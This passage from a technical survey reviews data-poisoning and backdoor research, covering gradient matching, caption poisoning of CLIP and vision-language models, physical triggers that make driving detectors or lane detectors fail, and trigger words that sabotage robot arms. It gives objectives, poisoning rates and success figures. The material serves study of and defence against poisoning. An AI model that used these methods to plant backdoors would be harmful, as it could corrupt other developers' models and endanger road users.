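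Later attacks needed less knowledge of the victim's model. Zhu (2019) noted in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that earlier clean-label attacks required complete knowledge of that model, and designed poisons to work on unknown ones. Another method, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it, so that small differences between feature extractors matter less. But *SAGE* (2026), which tests a way of cleaning poisoned data, still assumes the attacker has the exact extractor for both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. That assumption is reasonable when a developer fine-tunes a popular public network, but not when a company has trained its own and kept the weights private.

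### Gradient matching

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the network's weights would increase the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. If an attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the network towards the mistake the attacker wants. A labeller would notice the wrong label, so Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, looked for correctly labelled images whose gradients push the network the same way.

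The attacker starts with a network that someone has trained on clean data and calculates the gradient for the target with the wrong label. They then pick a small number of training images from the class they want the target to end up in, and alter the pixels slightly to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^t),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i\big)\Big)$$

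Here, $f_\theta$ is the whole network, $x^t$ is the target and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label. The $P$ poisoned images are $x_i$, with changes $\Delta_i$ and correct labels $y_i$. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when the poisoned images together push the weights in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

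The poisoned images' gradients have to match the direction of the target's gradient only when added together. In a network with two weights, suppose the target's gradient is (2, 1), one poisoned image has the gradient (3, −1), and another has (1, 3). Each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the target's gradient, so either image alone would move the weights in a somewhat different direction. But the two gradients add up to (4, 2), which points the same way as (2, 1). Someone who inspected either image separately would find only part of the effect.

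Gradient matching works on networks trained from scratch because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of features. Feature collision places a poisoned image close to the target in one extractor's feature space, but the two are no longer close when training produces a different extractor. Gradient matching compares the gradients for the weights in every layer, so the poisoned images affect both the features the network learns and its decision boundary.

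This argument has a gap, because the attacker matches the gradients only for the weights of the finished clean network, while the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues prove that sufficiently small training steps reduce the attacker's loss if the gradients stay aligned throughout, but they can't guarantee this alignment. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) makes the same objection, noting that the gradients keep changing during training. The evidence that alignment carries over is experimental. Geiping and colleagues found that the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase on clean data.

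The most impressive result is on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of them, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and then trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, from scratch. The network misclassified the target as the attacker's class 80% of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. *MetaPoison* (2020), an earlier attack on networks trained from scratch, simulated several steps of the victim's training for many networks. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would have needed over 500 days of processor time for the same task.

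They also compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The figures are success rates for networks trained from scratch.

| Method | Small 6-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope's objective | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35% | 43% |

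The attacker could make larger pixel changes on the small network, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. But the second column shows that feature collision, which never failed in the dog-and-fish experiment, almost never worked on a deeper network trained from scratch.

Ordinary training practices can weaken gradient matching. Developers often shift, crop and flip images at random during training so that the network doesn't depend on exact positions. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same random changes while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91%. The victim's choice of network also matters. On a benchmark with smaller pixel changes, poison designed on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against another ResNet-18 but only 8% of the time against an older design called VGG11. Designing the poison on a mixture of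 networks raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. The resulting model ranked the attacker's class first for the target image in one of five runs, and in the top five in all of them. This is some evidence that the attack can work against a real commercial service, but the test covered only one target and allowed pixel changes four times as large as in their main ImageNet result.

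### Image-text pairs

Attackers don't need to hide the poisoning in a dataset scraped from the web, because nobody reviews the captions and many already describe their pictures badly. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, could therefore return to plain mislabelling, without designing any pixels or having access to a model. Contrastive learning is CLIP's method of matching pictures to captions.

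To make such a model misread one photograph as a basketball, they paired the photograph with several different captions from the dataset that mention basketball. Variety matters because training can bring an image and a caption closer by changing the network that reads images, the network that reads text, or both. If every poisoned pair had the same caption, training might change only how the text network represents that caption and leave the photograph's representation as it was. With many captions, it is easier to change how the model represents the one photograph than how it represents all the captions.

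When 3 of the 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions were poisoned (0.0001%), the model assigned the photograph to the chosen class, one of 1,000, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a collection of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Each rate comes from training 32 models, and poisoning didn't measurably lower their accuracy on other pictures.

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis used many different photographs instead of one. They added the same small checkerboard patch to each and gave it a caption about the chosen class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, about half of the attacks succeeded when the model classified pictures by matching them to captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as almost perfectly successful at this poisoning rate,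 so it may well be stronger than the original figure suggests.

The patch changed how the model represented pictures. Two unrelated photographs normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but with the patch on both, the similarity was 0.78. The patch covered about half a percent of each picture but influenced the representation more than most of the rest of the picture did. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, describes these backdoors as changing the geometry of the representations as well as the boundaries between classes. Other developers reuse these representations, so the damage can spread to models that the attacker never sees.

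The backdoor doesn't always carry over to a classifier built on the poisoned model. The attacker controls where a picture lands among the model's representations, but not how the user's classifier labels that position. In some of Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the backdoor worked when the model matched pictures to captions but failed when they trained a new classifier on the same representations. They did not explain why. The attack also failed when the network had only a million weights, and when the patch was 2 by 2 pixels, though a 4 by 4 patch was enough.

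The very low poisoning rates partly reflect the size of the datasets. Carlini and Terzis point out that at the rates of earlier attacks, someone would have had to alter about a million images in CLIP's training data, which isn't realistic. But the gradient-matching attack on ImageNet, which changed the reading of a single picture, used only about twice as many images as the CLIP backdoor (about 640 against 300), even though its poisoning rate was five times as high (0.05% against 0.01%). The unreviewed captions clearly reduced the skill required. Geiping and colleagues needed a trained network and an optimisation procedure for each target, while Carlini and Terzis needed a photograph and some captions.

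### Current vision-language models

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody yet used contrastive classifiers where security was critical. Since then, developers have built networks like CLIP into vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in free text. LLaVA-1.5, a common test model, connects a CLIP image network to a language model through a small connector. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains only this connector in its main set-up, using 6,000 captioned pictures, 300 (5%) of them poisoned. The attack counts as successful when the model's description of a picture with the trigger includes a fixed taunting phrase.

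Other recent attacks produce output that is more believable than a taunt in the middle of a caption. *Shadowcast* (2024) uses pictures and texts that appear to match, and aims to change the model's answers to ordinary questions without a trigger. The backdoor in *Phantasia* (2026) makes the model answer a question that the attacker chose in advance instead of the user's. The answer looks plausible because it still refers to objects in the picture. With 1,000 poisoned examples, this worked for 73% of questions about pictures but only 20% of captions. Tripling the number of examples barely changed either rate, so the limit in captioning seems to come from the task or the method rather than from too few poisoned examples.

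Attackers have also gained more choice of triggers and outputs. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses concepts that already occur in natural images as triggers, so the attacker doesn't have to add a patch. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), the attacker poisons the model once and chooses its captions afterwards by making a new trigger for each one. With BadNets, changing the output would have meant poisoning the data and training the model again. *CBV* (2026) uses an image generator to make the poisoned images, and reports clean-label backdoors on four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL, that work about as well as backdoors made with mislabelled images.

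Gradient matching has reached a newer stage of training as well. Many developers finish a model with direct preference optimisation, in which each example contains a picture $I$, a question $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The loss for each example is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}\right]\right)$$

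where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned this stage by altering only the pictures, leaving the questions, answers and preferences correct. Their method approximates the victim's training as a single step from the model's public starting weights. It adjusts the pixels so that the gradient from the poisoned examples aligns with the gradient that would favour the attacker's answer on the target pictures. It then keeps the poisoned examples with the strongest predicted effect. In one task, the attack aimed to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still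 recognising Biden. Across their tasks, they report success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned.

Jian and Yang measured this on unaltered pictures that they had not used to design the poison. That goes further than the ImageNet experiment in "Witches' Brew", where each poisoned dataset targeted one specific picture. It is also closer to what an attacker would want, since a famous person appears in new photographs every day. The attacker designs the poison using the victim's starting weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. Jian and Yang also report that the attack transfers between models, so the attacker may not always need the exact weights.

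Poison can also make a model reveal other people's data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker picks 100 examples to extract from a training set of 200,000 and adds 100 poisoned examples for each, or 10,000 in all. Across three vision-language models, the paper reports that this raised the extraction rate for the chosen examples from 1–7% to 98%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The attack takes a lot of poison, about 5% of the original set, but the attacker then only has to query the model, whereas a backdoor in a road-sign reader requires putting something in front of a camera.

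Most of these experiments poison the data used to fine-tune open models that are small by current standards, and the attacker usually controls a few per cent of that data. They are good evidence of the risk to a company that fine-tunes such a model on examples from outside contributors. They are much weaker evidence of the risk to a large developer that starts training on billions of image-text pairs from the web, because the attacker's share would be far smaller and later training might weaken the effect.

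### General degradation

Some of the research on making image models worse overall comes from people who want to protect their own pictures. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) adds faint noise that makes the training error on a picture very small from the outset, so the network learns the noise as a shortcut and little about what the picture shows. This works best when every picture in a class carries the noise. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), altering only the bird pictures brought accuracy on birds close to zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. When a dataset mixes altered and clean pictures, the network can still learn from the clean ones. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) finds that adding altered pictures to clean ones usually raises accuracy slightly, so the altered pictures are nearly useless to the developer but do no real damage. The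 paper mainly studies another weakness, which is that a network already trained on other images can resist the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also notes that most methods assume training from scratch. Sabotaging a model with a small share of its data requires a different method. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) first chose the gradients that would do the most harm and then constructed data points to produce them. With as little as 1% of the data poisoned, this reduced neural networks to random guessing, though only in what they call a worst-case scenario.

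## Poisoned perception in vehicles and triggers made of real objects

In most poisoning experiments, researchers paste the trigger into the test pictures digitally, so it has the same pixels every time. To fool a car, someone has to put a real object in front of its camera, and the object looks slightly different in every image. It covers only a few pixels from far away, its outline changes with the viewing angle, low sun changes its colours, and a parked van may hide half of it. Image compression then removes fine detail. Faint pixel patterns are unlikely to survive these changes, so physical attacks generally use visible, ordinary objects such as clothes and traffic cones.

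Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how much a trigger's size and position matter. They poisoned an object detector so that a patch in the top-left corner made it label everything in the picture "person". A patch 50 pixels wide worked up to 87% of the time at its original size and position, and noticeably less often when they resized it. When they tried patches of 10 to 40 pixels at 144 positions across the picture, the average success rate was only about 4%. To overcome this, they photographed a real mug from several angles and added it to the training images at various sizes and positions. An attacker can therefore make a trigger work under changing conditions, but only if the poisoned data covers them.

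### Face recognition and worn objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested real objects as triggers on face recognition. They took 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and the rest with one of seven objects. As in BadNets, the poisoned photographs carried the wrong label, here the name of one chosen volunteer. The attacker had no control over training. The table gives the attack success rates when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. Networks without a backdoor gave the chosen name about 10% of the time.

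| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

The earrings failed because the networks relied on the centre of the face to identify people, so they learned little from an object at the edge. When the researchers digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face, it worked 99% of the time on VGG16. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, success fell to 81%.

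Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop the larger triggers, and the bandana still worked on 95% of stills from a phone video filmed in a new setting. But most of the original photographs were well-lit and taken from the front, and the study didn't report success by distance. Distance also matters less for face recognition than on a road. The software often crops the picture to the face first, so sunglasses fill about the same share of it at any distance, while a cone ahead of a moving car starts as a few pixels and grows.

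The attack required poisoning a large share of the training photographs, between 15% and 25%. In a weaker version, the attacker supplied the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. Four of the six remaining triggers worked at least 97% of the time, while the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because networks trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones.

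When a backdoor's trigger is a real object, similar objects can set it off by accident. Wenger and colleagues tried 26 everyday accessories on the networks with the bandana backdoor, and more than half of the accessories activated it over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, but only because three volunteers wore glasses in their correctly labelled photographs. Without those three in the training set, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it every time. A developer may notice such mistakes during ordinary testing, but an attacker can reduce them by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects to the training data.

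### Objects that vanish, appear or change class

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, but cars need an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, class and confidence score. Annotators draw a box around every object in the training pictures, and the loss combines errors in class and box position. The network learns to treat any part of a picture without a box as background.

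*ODPure* (2026) distinguishes three effects of a backdoor in an object detector: an object changes class, an object disappears, or a false object appears in an empty space. The simplest way to produce them is to add the trigger to training pictures and change a bounding box's label, delete the box or draw an extra one. A deleted box may well attract less suspicion than a wrong label, because annotators sometimes overlook objects. False objects can also be dangerous. *BadDet* (2022) gives the example of a non-existent person on a motorway, which could make a self-driving car brake and cause a crash.

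An attacker may not need to alter the bounding boxes. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) made object detectors miss real objects or report absent ones without changing any annotations. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, they report a success rate above 92% with 5% of the training images poisoned.

Other researchers have filmed real triggers. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the trigger was a T-shirt bought online, and the detector failed to find the person wearing it. The attack's success rate reached 100% in most indoor, outdoor and crowd scenes. When the victim instead fine-tuned a ready-made model that already had the backdoor, the success rate against one detector, CenterNet, averaged 78%. Both set-ups assume that the attacker trains or supplies the model. *TransCAB* (2022) also used a T-shirt but kept the annotations correct, which suits an attacker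 who can only contribute data. *FIGhost* (2025) marked traffic signs with fluorescent ink. In one example, a vision-language model was prompted to identify the sign, and its output was that there wasn't one.

Distance and angle seem to be less of an obstacle in newer work. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses interactions between objects as its trigger, instead of the appearance of a single object. In four videos with varied light, angle and distance, the attack made the detector miss or misclassify objects nearly 100% of the time. In two videos with more extreme views, the rate was about 5% lower. The paper reports that earlier physical triggers worked only up to 10 metres, a short distance for a moving car.

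### Lane detection on the road

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked lane detectors, which output the lines that mark the edges of a lane, and tested the attack on two real vehicles. The trigger was two traffic cones close together in the next lane, near the line, one upright and the other on its side. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers found no such arrangement in ordinary traffic datasets.

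The researchers edited traffic cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public lane dataset, and redrew the lane line to veer left. A dishonest labelling firm could do this without knowing which model its client will train. The researchers measured the error as the angle, seen from the vehicle, between the end of the true lane and the end of the predicted lane. In pictures with the cones, the average error was between 18.5° and 25.7° across four types of lane detector, compared with 0.8° to 3.1° for unpoisoned ones. Twenty poisoned images, about 0.55% of the dataset, were nearly as effective as a hundred. On pictures without the cones, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as before.

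Anyone who looked at these images would see that the annotated line was wrong, so the researchers also designed a version with correct annotations. Software normally shrinks each picture before training, and the small picture depends heavily on certain pixels of the large one. By adjusting those pixels, the researchers made a picture that shows a right-hand bend without cones at full size but a left-hand bend with cones after shrinking. The annotation describes a right-hand bend, so it looks correct to a human checker but is wrong for the shrunken picture the network trains on. This version produced average gaps of 21° to 35°. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but nearly all of the 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers examined used one of two methods, and an attacker could prepare images for both.

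For the physical tests, they used a Baidu Apollo vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This shows that poisoned images can cause a real collision, but the paper doesn't report how many road tests were run or how many failed, so the failure rate is unclear.

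Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96% on the public dataset. But their appendix reports very low success rates with a conventional measure, which they reject because it counts every lane line in the picture, while the attack affects only the vehicle's own lane. That objection is reasonable, but the 96% is still hard to interpret, so the measured angles are better evidence.

Cones used as a trigger have to be in the right place and at the right distance from the vehicle. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced them with mud spots of many shapes, on the road or the lens, that activate the backdoor from different viewpoints. They report a higher success rate than earlier attacks in both digital and physical tests. Because the trigger is so flexible, real mud could presumably activate the backdoor too.

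### Models that plan from camera images

Some newer driving systems replace the separate detectors with one or two large models that turn camera images into a planned path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked an open-source pair of such models, VaViM and VaVAM. VaViM predicts the next video frames from a front camera, and VaVAM uses VaViM's internal representation of that future to plan the car's path.

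Each poisoned clip has eight frames. The researchers added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four and left the last four unaltered, with no rider. A model fine-tuned on these clips learns to predict that the rider will disappear. The researchers then trained the planning model on unaltered data only. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the prediction model left the rider out of all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, it did so and the planner also kept going when it should have slowed or stopped. Both failures occurred together in 12.5% of tests with an unpoisoned model.

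The trigger wasn't fully specific, since a rider in blue caused the double failure in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. A developer who tested the model on many cyclists might therefore notice a problem. These percentages may rest on a small test, because the paper lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting. All the tests used recorded clips from one camera, and Shuai and colleagues did not measure collisions. The study is still unusually informative because it follows the error from the image to the planned path, and the attacker never touches the planner's training data.

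Vision-language models that describe a scene and recommend an action are also vulnerable. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon made the model recommend sudden acceleration 92% of the time, with false activations in 0.3% of real-world data. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combined graffiti with a change of language in the instruction and reported 90% average success at a poisoning rate of 2.5%. An attacker who can change the instruction already has some access to the car's software, so the balloon is the more realistic trigger. The backdoor in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections to slow down the model's answer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during each second of delay.

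Other cars can also serve as the trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a driving model behaves unsafely when nearby vehicles follow a particular computer-generated pattern of movement. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), the attacker makes small changes to the surroundings where a car collects its training data, without ever handling the dataset. The car then learns a false association from genuine recordings. The researchers demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator.

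When a model is tested on a recorded clip, a wrong decision doesn't change the next frame, so the model can't recover or make the error worse. A simulator can include that feedback, but it simulates the camera and the weather too. A test on a moving vehicle includes the feedback, a real camera and real weather. Of the tests described here, only the lane-detection runs did this on a road.

### From a missed object to the brakes

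Most cars with separate perception software use detections from several frames to decide when to brake. A tracker links the bounding boxes from one frame to the next and estimates how each object is moving. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a cyclist whose jacket is a trigger that hides them from the car's detector. The detector runs 20 times a second, and the tracker drops an object after it has been missing for ten frames, or half a second. The car needs about 21 metres to stop, 7 before the brakes take effect and 14 of hard braking, and it brakes as late as it safely can. If the jacket works from 30 metres, the tracker drops the cyclist at about 23 metres, so the planner never starts braking and the car hits the cyclist at full speed. If the jacket works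 only within 10 metres, the car has already slowed to about 42 km/h by then, and the outcome depends on whether it keeps braking after the tracker drops the cyclist.

Seeing the same object in many frames lets a vehicle correct random errors very well. A detector that randomly misses a cyclist in half of all frames would miss ten frames in a row about one time in a thousand. But a trigger usually stays in view, so the errors it causes are likely to occur in consecutive frames. An attack that succeeds on 50% of single images could therefore cause almost no crashes if the misses are scattered, or a crash in half of all encounters if the misses are concentrated in those encounters.

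*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks on four detectors together with the rest of the driving software. It found limitations that kept the earlier attacks from reliably affecting the whole vehicle, and designed a stronger attack that accounted for the other components. These were evasion attacks, but a tracker handles a missed object the same way whatever caused the miss, so high success rates against a detector alone probably overstate the danger of poisoning as well.

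Other sensors can help if they are independent of the poisoned model. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would still register a solid object where the cyclist is, and so might radar. The benefit depends on how the car combines its sensors. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, a vanished cyclist is less dangerous, but a false pedestrian can still stop the car. If two sensors must detect an object before the car brakes, a false pedestrian is less likely to stop it, but the car can still fail to brake for the cyclist. If a single network combines all the sensors, poisoned annotations can train it to ignore the lidar as well.

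A lane detection error is harder to correct, because painted lines are flat and a distance sensor may not pick them up. A detailed map with accurate positioning could reveal the error. Without one, an independent obstacle sensor could probably have stopped the test vehicle before it reached the trees, but not before it left its lane.

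## How poisoned demonstrations change a robot's behaviour

A VLA model turns camera images directly into motor commands, without the tracker or planner that can limit the damage from an error in a car with separate perception software. Whoever records or edits a demonstration chooses the commands in it, so an attacker who does either can put the wrong movement into the training data.

### How a few episodes tie a trigger to an action

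Behaviour cloning looks for the model whose actions differ least, on average, from the recorded ones. If an attacker supplied a share $\rho$ of the training pairs, that average has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x),\,a)\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x^{\tau}),\,a^{\dagger})\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x$ is an ordinary input (images, instruction and joint positions) and $a$ is the action the human took. In the poisoned pairs, $x^{\tau}$ is an input with the trigger and $a^{\dagger}$ is the action the attacker chose.

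With three poisoned episodes and 320 clean ones, $\rho$ is about 1%, but the second part still matters because the model can tell the poisoned inputs from the clean ones. If it couldn't, the poison would have little effect. Suppose 320 episodes put a joint at 20° in some situation and three put it at 90°. If all the inputs looked the same, the single answer with the smallest squared error would be the average, 20.65°, so the poison would move the joint by less than a degree.

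Now suppose the three poisoned episodes also have an unusual word in their instructions. The model can bring both parts of the loss to zero by outputting 20° without the word and 90° with it. No clean episode contains the word, so none of them trains the model to output 20° when the word is present. The poisoning rate affects how strongly training favours learning this exception, but once the model has learned it, a low rate doesn't shift the 90° output towards 20°.

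A model learns the poisoned behaviour more easily if the poisoned actions follow a rule. Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned action on SmolVLA in five real tasks. With random movements, the attack succeeded 68–76% of the time, and the model succeeded at its normal tasks 69–79% of the time. When each recorded action was reversed, so that a movement to the left became an equal movement to the right, attack success rose to 89–92% and normal success to 90–92%. Guo and colleagues suggest that random movements vary so much that the model treats them as outliers.

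Once the robot is running, its actions and its inputs form a loop:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(I_t, T, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the current images, $T$ is the instruction, $s_t$ is the joint positions, and $\mathcal{F}$ represents the physical world, which determines where action $a_t$ takes the arm. The robot has to continue from wherever its last mistake left it. If the gripper opens for a moment while holding a cup over the edge of a table, the cup falls. The robot may then fail at its task even if the trigger disappears, because the demonstrations probably never showed how to pick up a cup from the floor.

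The same loop can also undo an attack. If the arm strays by a few millimetres, the next image shows the cup slightly off-centre, and the model may correct its reach. An attacker therefore has to cause a mistake that the robot can't reverse, keep the trigger in view, or act while the model isn't using new images.

### The Lego experiment in detail

In the Lego experiment, Bühler and Schutera tied the word "!Imperio" to a fixed position of a real SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints. They recorded 400 clean episodes of 15 seconds each, using 320 for training and 80 for testing. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on the clean training episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of that model for another 40,000 steps each, adding no poisoned episodes for the first, one for the second and three for the third.

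Each version attempted the task 120 times, 30 times with an ordinary instruction and 90 times with the word at the start, middle or end of the instruction. An attempt succeeded if the brick was in the square within 30 seconds. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
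| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

Bühler and Schutera describe the effect of one poisoned episode as a fall from 50% to 6.7%. The correct baseline is the unpoisoned model's 27.8% with the trigger word, which makes the effect about half as large. The word probably harmed the unpoisoned model because that model had never seen such an instruction.

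The difference between 25 and 6 successes in 90 attempts is too large to be luck in the attempts alone. But Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each row, so they can't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that it can vary widely. In simulation, they used the word "carefully" as a trigger and trained three models on data with 0.31% of the episodes poisoned, which is one or two out of 432. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. To produce those figures, the attack must have worked more than 90% of the time on one model and almost never on the other two. Repeating the Lego experiment with one poisoned episode could well give a different figure.

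One poisoned episode also didn't teach the arm the attacker's pose. It seems instead to have made the model more sensitive to a strange word. Bühler and Schutera compared each model's predicted joint positions with those recorded in the 80 test episodes, and converted the error to a scale from 0, the worst result in the study, to 1, the best. Every version scored about 0.94 without the trigger word. The version with one poisoned episode still scored 0.94 when the word was present, so it was moving in roughly the right way but missing the brick or the square. The version with three scored 0.17, which suggests that it had learned the attacker's pose.

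The poisoned episodes always had the trigger word at the front of the instruction. A model trained with three of these episodes failed every attempt when the word appeared, wherever it was placed. Its score for how closely it followed the normal movement was lowest with the word at the front, as in training (0.05, compared with 0.18 in the middle and 0.27 at the end). Bühler and Schutera tested only one trigger word, one task and one kind of arm, and they tried only to stop the arm from working.

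### What an attacker can make the robot do

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, groups the results of poisoning into general disruption, control by the attacker and gradual drift. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three attacks on the same simulated task, in which a robot should put a can of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. In the first, the arm moves away from the objects. In the second, it reaches for the right object, but its gripper opens and interrupts the task. In the third, it picks up and carries a box marked as toxic instead, which could look like competent work to anyone who didn't know the instruction.

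In the four attacks below, the attacker can change some of the training data but not the training process. State Backdoor, by Guo and colleagues, makes the robot fail its task, and an attack by Xu, Li and colleagues makes it open its gripper. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) make the robot drift off course. GoBA, from *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), makes it carry out a different task. The simulated results all come from LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks. A dash means that the main results include no real arm.

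| Attack | Effect on the robot | Trigger | Episodes poisoned | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | Fails the task | Starting arm position | 10% | 43–90% | 90–98% |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | Red dot (simulation), blue cube (real) | 0.31% (simulation), 4% (real) | 98.7% | 20% |
| SilentDrift | Drifts off course | Red dot | 2% | 93% | – |
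| GoBA | Moves a different object | Box with a warning label | 10% | 58% or 97%, depending on the model | – |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because each row measures success differently. State Backdoor counts an attack as successful if the robot fails its task, while DropVLA counts one as successful if the gripper opens within a twentieth of a second. SilentDrift reports the relative fall in the robot's success rate, and GoBA reports the share of attempts in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

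### Failing the task

For State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and poisoned 10% of the demonstrations. They tested five models on an SO-101, with 100 attempts per task.

To find a trigger position, the attacker uses a search program that starts with 50 small random changes to the normal position. The program trains a stand-in model on each change and scores it on how well the model learns the wrong actions, how well the model still does its normal task, and how small the change is. It keeps the best candidates, blends them, adds small random variations and repeats the process. Changing the stand-in model altered the results by less than 5%, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

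The arm leaves its starting position as soon as it moves, so it isn't obvious why the attack continues after that. A likely explanation is that each action affects the model's next input. A reversed first movement takes the arm somewhere that only the poisoned episodes went, and in those episodes the next action was also reversed, so each wrong position may lead to another. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* points out that OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, doesn't take joint positions as an input, so this can't be the whole explanation for that model. Perhaps OpenVLA recognised the unusual position in the camera images, or Guo and colleagues adapted the model.

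Guo and colleagues give no success rate on the real arm for an unpoisoned model that starts from the trigger position. The clean demonstrations presumably all begin from nearly the same position, so a model trained on only 100 of them might struggle from a different one even without poisoning. The search favours small changes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

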